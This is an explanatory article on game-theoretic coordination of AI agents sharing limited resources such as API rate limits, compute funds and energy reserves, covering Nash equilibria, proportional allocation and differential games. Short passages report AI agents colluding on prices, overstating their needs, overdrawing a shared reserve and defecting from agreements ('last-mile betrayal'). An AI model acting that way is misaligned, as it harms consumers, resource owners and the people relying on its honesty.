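# Coordinating AI agents that share a limited resource: cooperative and non-cooperative solutions

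## Stating the problem: the resource, the agents and the two kinds of solution

A shared resource is one that several agents can use, where each unit one agent takes is unavailable to the others. Examples are bandwidth, computing time, charging slots for electric vehicles and stored energy. When the agents are AI systems, someone has to either decide how much each may use or accept the use that results when nobody decides. The theory comes mostly from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Its two benchmarks for any given case are the use that gives the agents the highest total benefit and the use that results when each agent considers only its own benefit.

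In game theory, an agent is anything that selects actions according to a strategy. In current AI, the word usually has a narrower meaning. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a large language model wrapped in software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, act through the available tools and observe the outcome.

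Such agents call a model provider's service dozens of times in a session and can easily interfere with one another. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven coding agents started at once on a single API key, the credential by which a provider identifies a customer and counts its requests. Three agents failed because of dropped connections or server errors, each after consuming about 45,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text). The paper concludes that the service had room for all eleven and that starting them five seconds apart would have prevented every failure. This is plausible but not established, since it rests on one incident. On a simulated server, unscheduled groups of ten or more agents failed at rates of 72 to 100 per cent. Limiting the number of simultaneous requests did not solve the problem by itself, and automatic retrying accounted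 for most of the improvement.

### Fixed capacity and stock

The coding agents were competing for a fixed capacity, a resource that is replenished to the same amount each period. If the capacity is C and agent i takes xᵢ, the only constraint is that x₁ + … + xₙ does not exceed C in any period. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the documentation for access to its Claude models, gives the example of an organisation whose projects all share a limit of 40,000 input tokens per minute. A team that uses the whole allowance at noon leaves none for its colleagues at that moment, but the allowance is back by five past twelve.

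Real services are more complicated than the fixed-capacity model. Anthropic refills capacity continuously up to a maximum instead of resetting it every minute, and it applies a ramp limit, which holds an organisation's usage to its recent peak plus a step. Under this limit, heavy use a few minutes ago raises what is available now, so the periods are not independent. Ignoring this dependence, as the model does, is probably harmless as long as traffic does not jump.

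A stock is a resource whose present use changes how much is left later. A fishery is the textbook case. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, built an energy version, in which four language-model agents play prosumers, sites that both generate and consume electricity. Each has 7.25 kWh of surplus by day and 10 kWh of demand at night, and can ask a shared reserve for what it lacks. At full health the reserve holds K = 60 kWh. Contributions aside, it regrows each day by

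rS(1 − S/K),

where S is the energy in it and r is the regeneration rate. Regrowth is fastest when the reserve is half full. With r = 0.611, the scarcest setting in the main experiment, a reserve of 30 kWh regrows by about 9.2 kWh, and a reserve of 15 kWh by only 6.9. The four prosumers together fall 11 kWh short every night even if they save all their surplus. They cannot all take what they need for long, and if they try, later supply shrinks twice over, because there is less in the reserve and the remainder regrows more slowly. When time runs continuously, problems of this kind are called differential games.

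Sometimes the choice of model depends on how long a period is. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents with a pool of API credits that resets daily. The pool is a fixed capacity when each period is a day, but within a day it is a stock that does not regrow, so credits that one agent spends at nine in the morning are unavailable to every agent at four.

### What to write down first

To solve such a problem, we first have to specify who the agents are, what each can do, what each observes, what payoff each receives, and whether anyone can enforce an agreement. The energy experiment specifies all of these. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sketches an example of a resource with fixed capacity, a rate-limited API on which many AI assistants depend.

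| | Rate-limited API (Willis and colleagues) | Energy reserve (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Many assistants, each working for a different user, anonymous to one another | Four copies of one language model, each in the role of a prosumer |
| Actions | Consume aggressively or hold back | Store surplus, contribute to the reserve, switch off some demand, request energy |
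| Observations | The others' effects on the service, and nothing else about them | Own surplus, demand and battery; the reserve's level, condition and expected inflow |
| Payoff | Good service for the assistant's own user, with slower responses for all when too many consume aggressively | Continuity of the agent's own electricity supply |
| Enforceable agreements | None, and no channel for negotiating | None, and no communication or trading |

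The payoff row is the hardest to fill in. To compute their benchmarks, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues defined an agent's payoff per round as −(f + c/2), where f is the energy it takes from the utility grid because the reserve fell short and c is the demand it switched off. The agents never saw this formula, only a prompt in ordinary English asking them to keep their own operation going. A solver using the formula and a language model following the prompt may therefore not have the same objective.

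The other rows matter too. In both cases, an agent cannot see which of the others have overdrawn. If it could, it could respond by overdrawing too in the next round, and this strategy can sustain restraint that would otherwise break down.

### Two agents and one table

Suppose two agents, A and B, share a resource, and each can use it with restraint or heavily. The payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), with the actions renamed. The first number in each cell is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

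| | B restrained | B heavy |
|---|---|---|
| A restrained | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A heavy | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. In symbols, the strategies (s₁, …, sₙ) are an equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative rᵢ open to it,

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(rᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ is agent i's payoff and s₋ᵢ stands for what all the others do. In a table this small one can simply try the cells. When both are restrained, either agent can switch to heavy use and go from 3 to 4. When only one is restrained, that agent can switch and go from 0 to 1. When both use the resource heavily, a lone switch to restraint takes the switcher from 1 down to 0. So heavy use by both is the only equilibrium, and it is the non-cooperative solution of this game. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many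 players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided the players may randomise.

The joint optimum is the use of the resource that maximises the sum of the agents' payoffs. Here, both agents show restraint at the joint optimum and the total is 6, compared with 4 when only one does and 2 at the equilibrium. Adding payoffs assumes that their units are comparable. Nash considered this assumption unnecessarily restrictive for a theory of cooperation, but a coordinator who has to pick one allocation needs some way to weigh one agent's delay against another's, and the sum is the usual way.

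The efficiency ratio is the total value at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the total value at the best allocation, which here is 2/6, or one third. Some authors call this ratio the "price of anarchy" and others use the term for its inverse, so the same game can have a price of anarchy of one third or three. The definition specifies the worst equilibrium because a game can have several. If the reward for heavy use against a restrained partner falls from 4 to 2, mutual restraint also becomes an equilibrium, since an agent that abandons it now loses 1. Heavy use by both is still an equilibrium, so the ratio is still one third, but the agents now need only a way to settle on the better of the two. The eleven coding agents were probably closer to this case than to the original table, because they had one owner and none of them gained from a rival's crash.

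Willis and colleagues report a different number, welfare efficiency, which rescales total reward so that 0 is the lowest total achievable in the game and 1 is the highest. In the original table, no cell has a lower total than the equilibrium, so the equilibrium's welfare efficiency is 0, while its efficiency ratio is one third.

The cooperative solution is the joint optimum together with a rule for dividing the gain, carried out under a binding agreement. The gain in the table is 4 (6 less 2), and mutual restraint happens to split it evenly. If mutual restraint instead gave 5.5 to A and 0.5 to B, the total would be the same, but B would do better in the free-for-all. A would have to transfer 0.5 to B for B to lose nothing by agreeing, and more than that to give B a reason to agree.

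### Binding agreements, not kindness

In Nash's usage, "cooperative" and "non-cooperative" describe the game rather than the agents' character. A game is cooperative when the players can communicate and form coalitions (groups that choose their actions together) that are "enforced by an umpire", and non-cooperative when each participant acts independently.

If an umpire adds a fine of more than 1 for heavy use to the game in the table, heavy use gives a lower payoff than restraint whatever the other agent does, so even two completely selfish agents will hold back. Kindness changes the payoffs in a different way. If each agent gave the other's payoff the same weight as its own, each would maximise the total in the cell, and restraint would be the better choice whatever the other agent did, even without an umpire.

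Partial kindness may achieve nothing, though. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that provide a service together, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent receives the lower of the two numbers, and the agent that chose it gets a bonus of 4 (2 each if they tie). If both choose 7, each receives 9, but an agent that drops to 6 alone receives 10. If both choose 6, each receives 8, but an agent that drops to 5 alone receives 9. Dropping one level raises an agent's payoff in the same way at every level down to 0, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. The bonus is large relative to a scale of 7, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that with more quality levels the agents' interests can be arbitrarily close to fully aligned.

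Software can enforce a limit on AI agents. Anthropic lets an organisation with 40,000 tokens per minute cap one workspace at 30,000. The agents in that workspace cannot use the other 10,000, whatever they attempt, and the cap does not require their consent. Limits are harder to enforce between organisations because none of them can impose a cap on the rest. Reid and colleagues propose putting the controls in a contract that binds all the participants and in the infrastructure their agents share.

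Cooperative and non-cooperative game theory overlap. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) derives the cooperative solution in two ways, one of which models the bargaining that leads to the agreement as a non-cooperative game. Building an umpire for AI agents is similar in practice, because the fine or cap it imposes becomes another rule in a game where each agent still chooses for itself.

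### Whose payoffs go into the sum

The joint optimum maximises the agents' total payoff, which normally reflects the interests of the users or firms behind them. The owner of the resource may want something else. Anthropic says it sets limits to prevent misuse, manage capacity and distribute resources fairly among users, and none of these aims is the same as maximising the total value that users get. An owner who isn't a player can also suffer large losses. Willis and colleagues mention small code-hosting websites that went down under traffic from AI companies' crawlers competing to download training data.

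Cooperation between agents can also harm the public. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that people generally want firms to compete on price, so cooperation among pricing algorithms is something to prevent. Reid and colleagues make a similar point about collusion between AI agents, which typically benefits the organisations that deploy the agents at consumers' expense. They cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models and had no explicit channel for communicating with each other.

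The table can represent this if "restrained" means keeping prices up and "heavy" means undercutting. Mutual restraint gives the two sellers a total of 6. Suppose it leaves their customers 5 worse off, while mutual undercutting does customers no harm. The total for sellers and customers is then 1 under mutual restraint and 2 under mutual undercutting. A coordinator that chose the joint optimum for the sellers would therefore choose the worse outcome overall.

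### What the theory takes for granted

The solutions above rest on four assumptions about the agents.

1. Each agent maximises a payoff, and the coordinator knows what that payoff is.
2. Agents that have entered an agreement stay in it. Reid and colleagues describe a pattern they call last-mile betrayal, in which an agent builds up trust over time and defects when the stakes are highest.
3. Agents report their needs honestly. An agent in competition for a resource can overstate its priority, and an allocation that relies on the reports will then reward the overstatement.
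4. Agents act separately unless someone allows them to talk. Pricing agents can settle on high prices merely by watching each other's moves. Copies of one model raise a further difficulty, because each is likely to choose as the others do without any message passing between them.

People break all four, and economists have long studied how. Learned agents, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from solving the game they are in, are a newer case. Language models first learn from a vast amount of human text. Developers then train them further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, often on tasks such as programming where software can check the result. A model may go through all this training without encountering the payoffs of the particular resource it will later share. Its choices can also change with small differences in a prompt's wording, which no payoff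 table accounts for.

There is no strong reason to expect a learned agent to reach the Nash equilibrium, and it could take either less or more of the resource than it would at equilibrium. In *Mixed Motive Settings*, a teaching unit on agents whose interests partly overlap and partly conflict, the Cooperative AI Foundation describes current language models as very accommodating and not very strategic, and expects commercial pressure to change that. In contrast, the energy agents of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues overdrew a reserve that patient, self-interested agents would have preserved.

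## Dividing a fixed capacity: self-interested use against the best allocation

To judge how learned agents use a shared resource, we first need to know where the Nash equilibrium is and how much worse it is than the joint optimum. For a fixed capacity, we can compute both by hand in simple cases. The gap depends heavily on how the agents get access. Self-interest wastes at most a quarter of the total value, under fairly mild conditions, when agents bid for shares of a divisible resource, but it can waste all of the value when each agent can only try for a place or hold back.

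### Bidding for shares

In 1997 Frank Kelly proposed a way of dividing the capacity of a communication network that now bears his name. In the Kelly mechanism, also called proportional allocation, each agent i makes a bid bᵢ, which it pays in full, and receives a share of the capacity in proportion to its bid:

xᵢ = bᵢ / (b₁ + … + bₙ).

The capacity is 1, so the price per unit equals the sum of the bids. Each agent submits a single number, and the owner of the resource does not need to know what the agents want it for.

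Suppose two agents share a server, and each values the whole of it at 2 and half of it at 1. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, gave this game to language models. Agent 1's payoff is the value of its share less its bid:

u₁ = 2b₁/(b₁ + b₂) − b₁.

Agent 1 gains by bidding slightly more as long as 2b₂/(b₁ + b₂)² is greater than 1. At the equilibrium, this expression and the corresponding one for agent 2, 2b₁/(b₁ + b₂)², both equal 1, so the two bids must be equal. Setting both bids to b gives 1/(2b) = 1, so each agent bids 0.5. Each gets half of the server, which is worth 1 to it, and nets 0.5 after paying its bid. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half and nets 0.9.

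| | Each agent's share | Each agent nets | Owner receives | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid 0.5 | half | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Both bid 0.1 | half | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

The allocation is the same in both rows. Shares depend only on the ratio of the bids, so agents that cut their bids by the same factor keep the same shares. The extra 0.4 that each agent nets comes entirely from the owner.

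Yao and colleagues treat the low-bid outcome as the social optimum because they add up the agents' payoffs after payment and leave out the owner. They present the gap between this outcome and the equilibrium as an example of the inefficiency of selfish behaviour, which is misleading if the owner's payoff counts. Payments only move money between parties, so they cancel out when the owner is included, and the efficiency ratio of this game is then 1.

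Whether the agents' "cooperation" is collusion depends on who owns the server. If a cloud company rents it out, two customers whose agents settle on bids of 0.1 are in effect rigging an auction, and the company may buy less capacity next year as a result. If one firm owns the server and both agents, and the bids are internal credits, nobody loses money, but the firm can no longer tell from the total of the bids how badly it needs a second server.

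Low bids are also hard to sustain. Against a bid of 0.1, an agent's best reply is about 0.35, which gives it a net payoff of 1.21 and leaves the other agent with 0.35. The bidders' situation therefore closely resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the owner gains when they abandon low bids.

### Unequal agents and the three-quarters bound

When the two agents were identical, it did not matter which of them got which part of the server in equilibrium, because every part was worth the same to both. Suppose instead that agent 1 values a unit at 1 and a very large number of other agents value a unit at 1/2. The joint optimum gives everything to agent 1, for a total value of 1.

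For an agent that values a unit at v and gets a positive share x, the calculation above gives the equilibrium condition

v(1 − x) = p,

where p is the price. The factor 1 − x is there because a higher bid raises the price of every unit, including those the agent would have received anyway. An agent with a tiny share can ignore this. An agent with half the server cannot, so it holds its bid down.

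Each of the many small agents has a share close to 0, so the price must be 1/2. Agent 1's condition is then 1 − x = 1/2, so it gets half of the server. The other half goes to agents that get half as much value from it. Total value is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, compared with 1 at the joint optimum. The loss is smaller with fewer rivals. Agent 1 gets two thirds of the server against a single rival, for a total value of 0.83, and 0.52 of the server against ten, for a total of 0.76.

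Kelly's analysis had no such loss because he assumed that agents take the price as given. In this example, such agents would drive the price up to 1, where the others drop out and agent 1 gets the whole server. But agent 1 would then pay 1 for something worth 1 to it and net nothing. It nets a quarter by holding its bid down, so it has a good reason to bid strategically even though this lowers the total value.

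Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, proved that this is the worst case. Their theorem applies when two or more agents share a fixed and perfectly divisible capacity, and each agent's value satisfies the following conditions:

- It is measurable in money, and the agent's payoff is this value less its bid.
- It rises with every extra unit, but never by more than it rose for the unit before.
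- It has no jumps or kinks.
- It is not negative when the agent gets nothing.

Hajek and Gopalakrishnan had already shown that there is then exactly one Nash equilibrium. Its total value is at least 3/4 of the total at the joint optimum. No higher guarantee is possible, because in examples like the one above this fraction approaches 3/4 as the number of agents grows.

The proof searches for the worst case directly. Johari and Tsitsiklis first replace each agent's value curve with a straight line that has the same slope at the equilibrium. This leaves the equilibrium where it was, since the agents' conditions depend only on slopes, and it can only lower the guarantee. So it is enough to look at agents with a constant value per unit. Set the highest of these values to 1 and call that agent's share x₁. The equilibrium condition then fixes the value per unit of any other agent with share xᵣ at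 (1 − x₁)/(1 − xᵣ). Total value is lowest when the other agents are all alike and very numerous, and in the limit it equals

x₁ + (1 − x₁)²,

which has its minimum of 3/4 at x₁ = 1/2.

Some ordinary cases fall outside the conditions. A language model that needs 40 GB of memory to load gets nothing from 39, so the value of memory to it jumps at 40. When the owner can provide more capacity at a rising cost, rather than a fixed amount, the worst loss is 34 per cent instead of 25, according to *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply*. The theorem also assumes that agents know each other's values, as Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang (2015) point out in *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources*. This is a strong assumption for software agents working for different firms. However, Johari and Tsitsiklis extended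 the 3/4 guarantee to agents that need several resources at once and bid for each separately.

A coordinator who finds a quarter too much to lose can change the sharing rule. Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, make each share proportional to the bid raised to the power 1/α, where α is at most 1 and greater than 0, and charge everyone the same price per unit. Setting α to 1 gives the Kelly mechanism. A lower α gives more weight to high bids, and the guaranteed fraction of the best total rises to

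(1 + 2√α) / (1 + √α)²,

which is 0.89 for α = 1/4 and 0.99 for α = 1/100. There is a cliff at the end, though. At α = 0, the rule becomes an auction in which the highest bidders split the resource equally, and the efficiency ratio can be as low as 2/n with n agents.

These guarantees hold at equilibrium, which agents that are still learning may not have reached. Caragiannis and colleagues simulated ten agents that adjusted their bids with a standard learning algorithm. One agent valued the resource at between 0.9 and 1, and the others valued it at 0.1 or less. The average total value was 0.504 under the Kelly mechanism, well below three quarters of the best possible, and 0.922 with α = 0.1. So the choice of rule may matter more in practice than the difference between the guarantees suggests.

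### Trying for a place

Many resources cannot be divided into arbitrary shares. A charging slot, for example, is either free or occupied. In each round of the access game, N agents independently decide whether to try for one of C places. If at most C agents try, they all get in, but if more try, the resource is overloaded and nobody benefits.

This is a version of the El Farol bar problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes the classical version, in which customers cannot talk beforehand and must decide whether to go based only on past attendance. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) applies the problem to AI agents that draw energy, computing power or bandwidth from shared infrastructure.

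The simplest uncoordinated rule is for every agent to try with probability q = C/N, so that C agents try on average. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, uses this rule as a baseline for groups of seven small language models. The number of agents that try has a binomial distribution, so

P(overload) = Σ (N choose k) qᵏ(1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = C + 1, …, N.

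It is quicker to subtract the rounds without overload from 1. With seven agents and one place, they are the rounds in which nobody tries and those in which exactly one agent does:

1 − (6/7)⁷ − 7(1/7)(6/7)⁶ = 1 − 0.340 − 0.397 ≈ 0.26.

With two places, q is 2/7 and there is one more term to subtract:

1 − (5/7)⁷ − 7(2/7)(5/7)⁶ − 21(2/7)²(5/7)⁵ = 1 − 0.095 − 0.266 − 0.319 ≈ 0.32.

The resource is therefore overloaded in about 26 per cent of rounds with one place and 32 per cent with two. Adding capacity doesn't prevent this, because the agents then try more often. Even with six places for seven agents, overload occurs in 34 per cent of rounds. Places also go unused. With one place, nobody tries in 34 per cent of rounds, which leaves only 40 per cent in which the place serves an agent. A rota in which the agents take turns, C at a time, prevents overload and fills every place, provided every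 agent always has work to do.

Random choice does less damage in large groups, because fluctuations in the number of agents that try grow more slowly than the group. With 700 agents and 200 places, the proportions are the same as with seven agents and two places. If the 700 agents try a little less often, so that 180 try on average, overload falls to about 4 per cent of rounds, but a tenth of the capacity is left idle. If the seven agents reduce their attempts by the same proportion, overload still occurs in about 26 per cent of rounds.

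The coin-flip rule is a baseline that self-interested agents need not follow. Suppose an agent gets 1 if it is admitted, −1 if it tries and meets an overload, and 0 if it holds back. In one kind of equilibrium, the same C agents always try and the others never do. No agent gains by changing its behaviour, because an admitted agent that held back would get 0 instead of 1, and an outsider that tried would cause an overload and get −1 instead of 0. The total payoff is C, the highest possible, but N − C agents never get in.

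In the other relevant kind of equilibrium, every agent tries with the same probability. This is stable only if trying and holding back are equally good, since otherwise each agent would switch to the better option. Holding back yields 0, so trying must also yield 0 on average. The losses in overloaded rounds cancel the gains in the others, so the agents as a group get nothing from the resource. The efficiency ratio is therefore 0, whatever the size of the reward or the penalty. With seven agents and one place, each tries with a probability of about 0.11. Overload then occurs in 17 per cent of rounds, less often than under the coin-flip rule, but the place is empty in 45 per cent.

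*AI-Farol* (2026) cites a proof that the Nash equilibria of the bar problem are either unfair or inefficient, and this game has one of each. *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* finds a similar contrast in a game where agents choose between two sides and each wants to be on the smaller one. When the number of agents, N, is odd, the squared difference in size between the sides averages N if everyone chooses at random and is 1 if they have suitable fixed roles.

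Johnson uses different payoffs. If at most C agents try to use the resource, those that try get 1 and those that hold back get −1. If more than C try, the payoffs are reversed. With seven agents and one place, the total payoff is −5 when one agent tries and 3 when two agents try and overload the resource. A coordinator that maximised this total would therefore aim for overload. The frequency of overload, which Johnson also reports, is a better guide to how well the resource is being used.

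### Spreading out over several servers

In a congestion game, each agent chooses which of several resources to use, and its cost rises with the number of agents that choose the same one. *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions* (Lee, Abate and Wooldridge, 2025) studies the case in which every agent picks one of m identical resources, and each additional user of a resource raises the cost of using it by at least as much as the previous one did.

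In an example with seven agents and three servers, each agent's delay equals the number of agents on its server. The best split is three, two and two, with a total delay of 9 + 4 + 4 = 17. If each agent independently picks a server at random, the total averages 21.

Lee and colleagues argue that seven agents may fail to agree on the best split even when they can all talk to each other. Three of them have to share a server, while the other four share in pairs. Every agent would rather be in a pair than in the group of three, so the negotiation can go on forever.

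Their solution is a communication partition, which divides the agents into subgroups and lets each agent talk only within its own. The seven agents form two subgroups of three, with one agent left alone. Each subgroup of three puts one member on each server. Its members do not know which server the lone agent will pick, so all three expect the same delay and have no reason to envy each other. The lone agent picks any server. The servers always end up with three, two and two agents, without any negotiation over who uses the crowded one.

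The general theorem is that the agreements reached in the subgroups minimise total cost if and only if the size of every subgroup is a multiple of m, apart from at most one subgroup with fewer than m members. Having more than one such small subgroup can raise the total cost above the minimum. If we divide the seven agents into one group of three and two pairs, each pair will use two different servers, but the pairs cannot coordinate with each other. One time in three, both pairs leave out the same server, so the three servers have three, three and one agents, and the total delay is 19.

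This is a neat result, but it depends on several assumptions:

1. The servers are identical as far as the agents know. If one is known to be 10 per cent slower, even two agents with two servers can reach a deadlock over who gets the faster one.
2. Agents consider every server equally likely to attract the members of other subgroups. Copies of one language model may know better, for example if they all tend to pick the first server on a list.
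3. A subgroup finds an agreement whenever there is one that causes no envy, that no member gains by breaking and that the members cannot improve on. Lee and colleagues do not model the conversation itself.

The deadlock also depends on the requirement that the agents agree on a definite assignment. If they could draw lots to decide who uses the crowded server, they would all have the same prospects before the draw, and none would have reason to envy another. So partitions are probably most useful where agents have no lottery they all trust.

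### What each remedy needs

All the remedies described so far can prevent overload or crowding in the right circumstances, but they differ in how much information they require and whom the agents have to trust.

| Remedy | Information needed | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Central scheduler | Every agent's current need | Agents report honestly and obey; the scheduler is impartial |
| Rota | A list of the agents, the capacity and a common clock | Agents wait for their turn |
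| Shared random signal | One draw that everyone sees, and a different number for each agent | Nobody rigs the draw, and agents follow it |
| Price | Each agent's own value, and total demand for whoever sets the price | Agents pay what they owe and do not agree to bid low |
| Talk within subgroups | Who is in which subgroup, and how many servers there are | Members keep agreements that nobody enforces |

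A rota needs little information, but it can waste a lot of capacity when needs vary. Suppose seven agents share a resource that only one can use in each round. Each has work in 30 per cent of rounds, independently of the others, and work that isn't done at once is lost. A rota fills the place in 30 per cent of rounds, while a scheduler that knows who has work fills it in 92 per cent. This gain depends on honest reports, but agents that want the place have a reason to overstate their needs unless payments or checks discourage it.

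Whether agents will stick to a rota depends on what happens in an overload. With the payoffs above, an agent that tries out of turn gets −1 instead of 0, so the rota needs no enforcement. Many services, however, only turn away the excess. If two agents try for one place and the service picks one at random, the agent that tried out of turn gets in half the time and may lose nothing when it doesn't. The rota then needs enforcement, such as access keys that work only during the holder's turn. A staggered start for the eleven coding agents would not have needed enforcement, since they all had the same owner.

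A shared random signal replaces the fixed order with a new draw each round. This treats the agents equally, and no one has to keep track of turns, but each agent must have a different position in the draw. Giving every agent the same information can make crowding worse. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found that language-model agents tended to crowd onto a server when they all saw evidence that it had recovered. Giving the agents distinct numbers spread them out in two models.

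Prices work well when agents value a place differently. If seven agents value a place at 1 through 7 and there are two places, any price between 5 and 6 admits the two agents that value a place most. The agents reveal only whether they are willing to pay, although the owner may need trial and error to find the right price. If all seven value a place equally, no price can select two of them. They all want to pay if the price is below that value, none do if it is above, and they are indifferent if it is equal, so the owner needs another way to decide who gets in.

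Combining communication with bidding can backfire, because agents that talk to spread out over several servers can use the same channel to agree on bids of 0.1 instead of 0.5. An owner that sells capacity therefore has a reason to keep bidders from communicating, and a coordinator that relies on communication would do better to ration capacity without charging for it.

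## Solving for a resource that persists: the joint plan and the self-interested one

Overusing a stock, unlike overusing a fixed capacity, leaves less for later. Each agent therefore has to weigh using the resource now against saving it for later, and the others may take part of what it saves. We can model this problem as a differential game, in which the agents' actions change the stock according to a differential equation. Most differential games have to be solved numerically, but a few have exact solutions, and the one below can be solved by hand.

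### A fund that pays for computing time

Suppose n agents pay for their computing time out of one fund. The fund holds x and earns interest at rate r, and agent i spends at the rate cᵢ. The balance then changes at the rate

ẋ = rx − (c₁ + … + cₙ),

where the dot stands for change per unit of time. An agent that spends at the rate c gets a payoff of ln c, the natural logarithm of c. Going from 10 to 20 is then worth as much as going from 100 to 200, and spending nothing at all is infinitely bad.

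Agents care less about later payoffs. A payoff t years ahead has the weight e^(−dt), where d is the discount rate, so each agent's total payoff is

∫ e^(−dt) ln cᵢ dt, from now to infinity.

The discount rate can represent impatience or a constant risk that the arrangement ends. In the examples, the fund starts at 1,000, r is 5 per cent a year and d is 2 per cent a year. At that discount rate, a payoff 35 years away counts about half as much as one today. If the rates are per day instead, every "year" below becomes a day. In the formulas below, dx means d times x.

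### The value of a balance

The simplest case is one agent that has the fund to itself. Let V(x) be the highest total payoff it can get from a balance of x. In the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, V(x) acts like the price of an investment. An investor who requires a return of d must get it from the current payout plus the change in price. Here the payout is the payoff from current spending, and the price changes because the balance does.

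To put this in symbols, take a short time step of length h. During the step, the agent gets a payoff of h ln c, the balance changes by h(rx − c), and everything after the step loses a fraction dh of its weight:

V(x) = max over c of { h ln c + (1 − dh) V(x + h(rx − c)) }.

For small h, the last V is close to V(x) + hV′(x)(rx − c), where V′(x) is the value of one more unit in the fund. Subtracting V(x) from both sides, dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero gives the equation:

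dV(x) = max over c of { ln c + V′(x)(rx − c) }.

*Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 2026) gives the general form, which allows other payoffs and growth laws, and more than one stock.

The right-hand side is largest when 1/c = V′(x), where 1/c is what the agent gains by spending one more unit and V′(x) is what it loses by having one unit less in the fund.

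The hard part is usually to find V. Logarithms make it easy. If the balance doubles, the agent can double its spending at every later moment. This adds ln 2 to its payoff at each moment, or (ln 2)/d in total. V must therefore have the form

V(x) = (ln x)/d + B,

where B is a constant. Then V′(x) = 1/(dx), and the condition 1/c = V′(x) gives c = dx. The agent spends 2 per cent of the balance each year, and the fund grows at r − d, or 3 per cent.

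The spending rule does not depend on the interest rate. A higher rate makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes the agent richer, and with logarithmic payoffs the two effects cancel exactly.

### The joint plan

A coordinator that wants the joint optimum maximises the sum of the n payoffs. If W(x) is the highest possible sum, the equation becomes

dW(x) = max over c₁, …, cₙ of { ln c₁ + … + ln cₙ + W′(x)(rx − c₁ − … − cₙ) }.

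Doubling the balance now doubles the spending of n agents, so W(x) is (n/d) ln x plus a constant, and W′(x) = n/(dx). Setting 1/cᵢ equal to this gives

cᵢ = dx/n.

Together, the agents spend what a lone agent would, and they split it equally. Two agents with a fund of 1,000 each spend 10 in the first year. The fund earns 50 and pays out 20, so it grows by 3 per cent. The growth rate stays at 3 per cent however many agents there are.

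### What self-interested agents do

Without an agreement, each agent chooses its own spending and must predict what the others will do. If everyone can see the balance, it is natural to assume that everyone's spending depends on it. A feedback equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each agent follows a rule that sets its spending based only on the current balance. The agent therefore spends the same amount whenever the balance is the same, regardless of the date or who ran the balance down.

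Suppose every other agent j spends a fixed share sⱼ of the balance. Agent i's equation is then

dVᵢ(x) = max over cᵢ of { ln cᵢ + Vᵢ′(x)(rx − cᵢ − Sx) },

where S is the sum of the others' shares. If the balance doubles, everyone's spending can double, so the earlier argument still applies: Vᵢ(x) is (ln x)/d plus a constant, and agent i's best choice is cᵢ = dx. This is true whatever shares the others take. So each agent spends dx, the group spends ndx, and the fund grows at r − nd.

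| Number of agents | Growth under the joint plan | Growth at the feedback equilibrium | Each agent's first-year rate, joint plan | Each agent's first-year rate, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 3% | 1% | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 3% | −1% | 6.7 | 20 |
| 4 | 3% | −3% | 5 | 20 |

The fund still grows with two agents but runs down with three, even though each agent spends the same 2 per cent that it would spend alone.

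This is because saving earns an agent less when others can spend the savings. A unit left in the fund earns 5 per cent a year, but each of the other agents will spend 2 per cent of it. With one other agent, the saver's return is 3 per cent, one point above its discount rate of 2 per cent, so its spending grows at 1 per cent. With two others, the return is 1 per cent, which is below the discount rate, so each agent prefers to spend early and let its spending fall.

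Long, Shimomura and Takahashi (1997), in *Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games*, express the same idea as a change in patience. Agents at a feedback equilibrium use the resource as though nobody responded to the stock but everyone had a higher discount rate. The increase in the rate equals the combined share that the other agents take. In the fund, the higher rate is d + (n − 1)d = nd, so three agents with a discount rate of 2 per cent run the fund down just as a single owner with a rate of 6 per cent would.

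Agents that differ in patience get unequal amounts. With logarithmic payoffs, agent i spends dᵢx, where dᵢ is its own discount rate. If one agent's rate is 2 per cent and the other's is 4, the second always spends twice as much as the first, and the fund shrinks by 1 per cent a year. The more patient agent does not make up the difference later, because both spend from the same shrinking balance.

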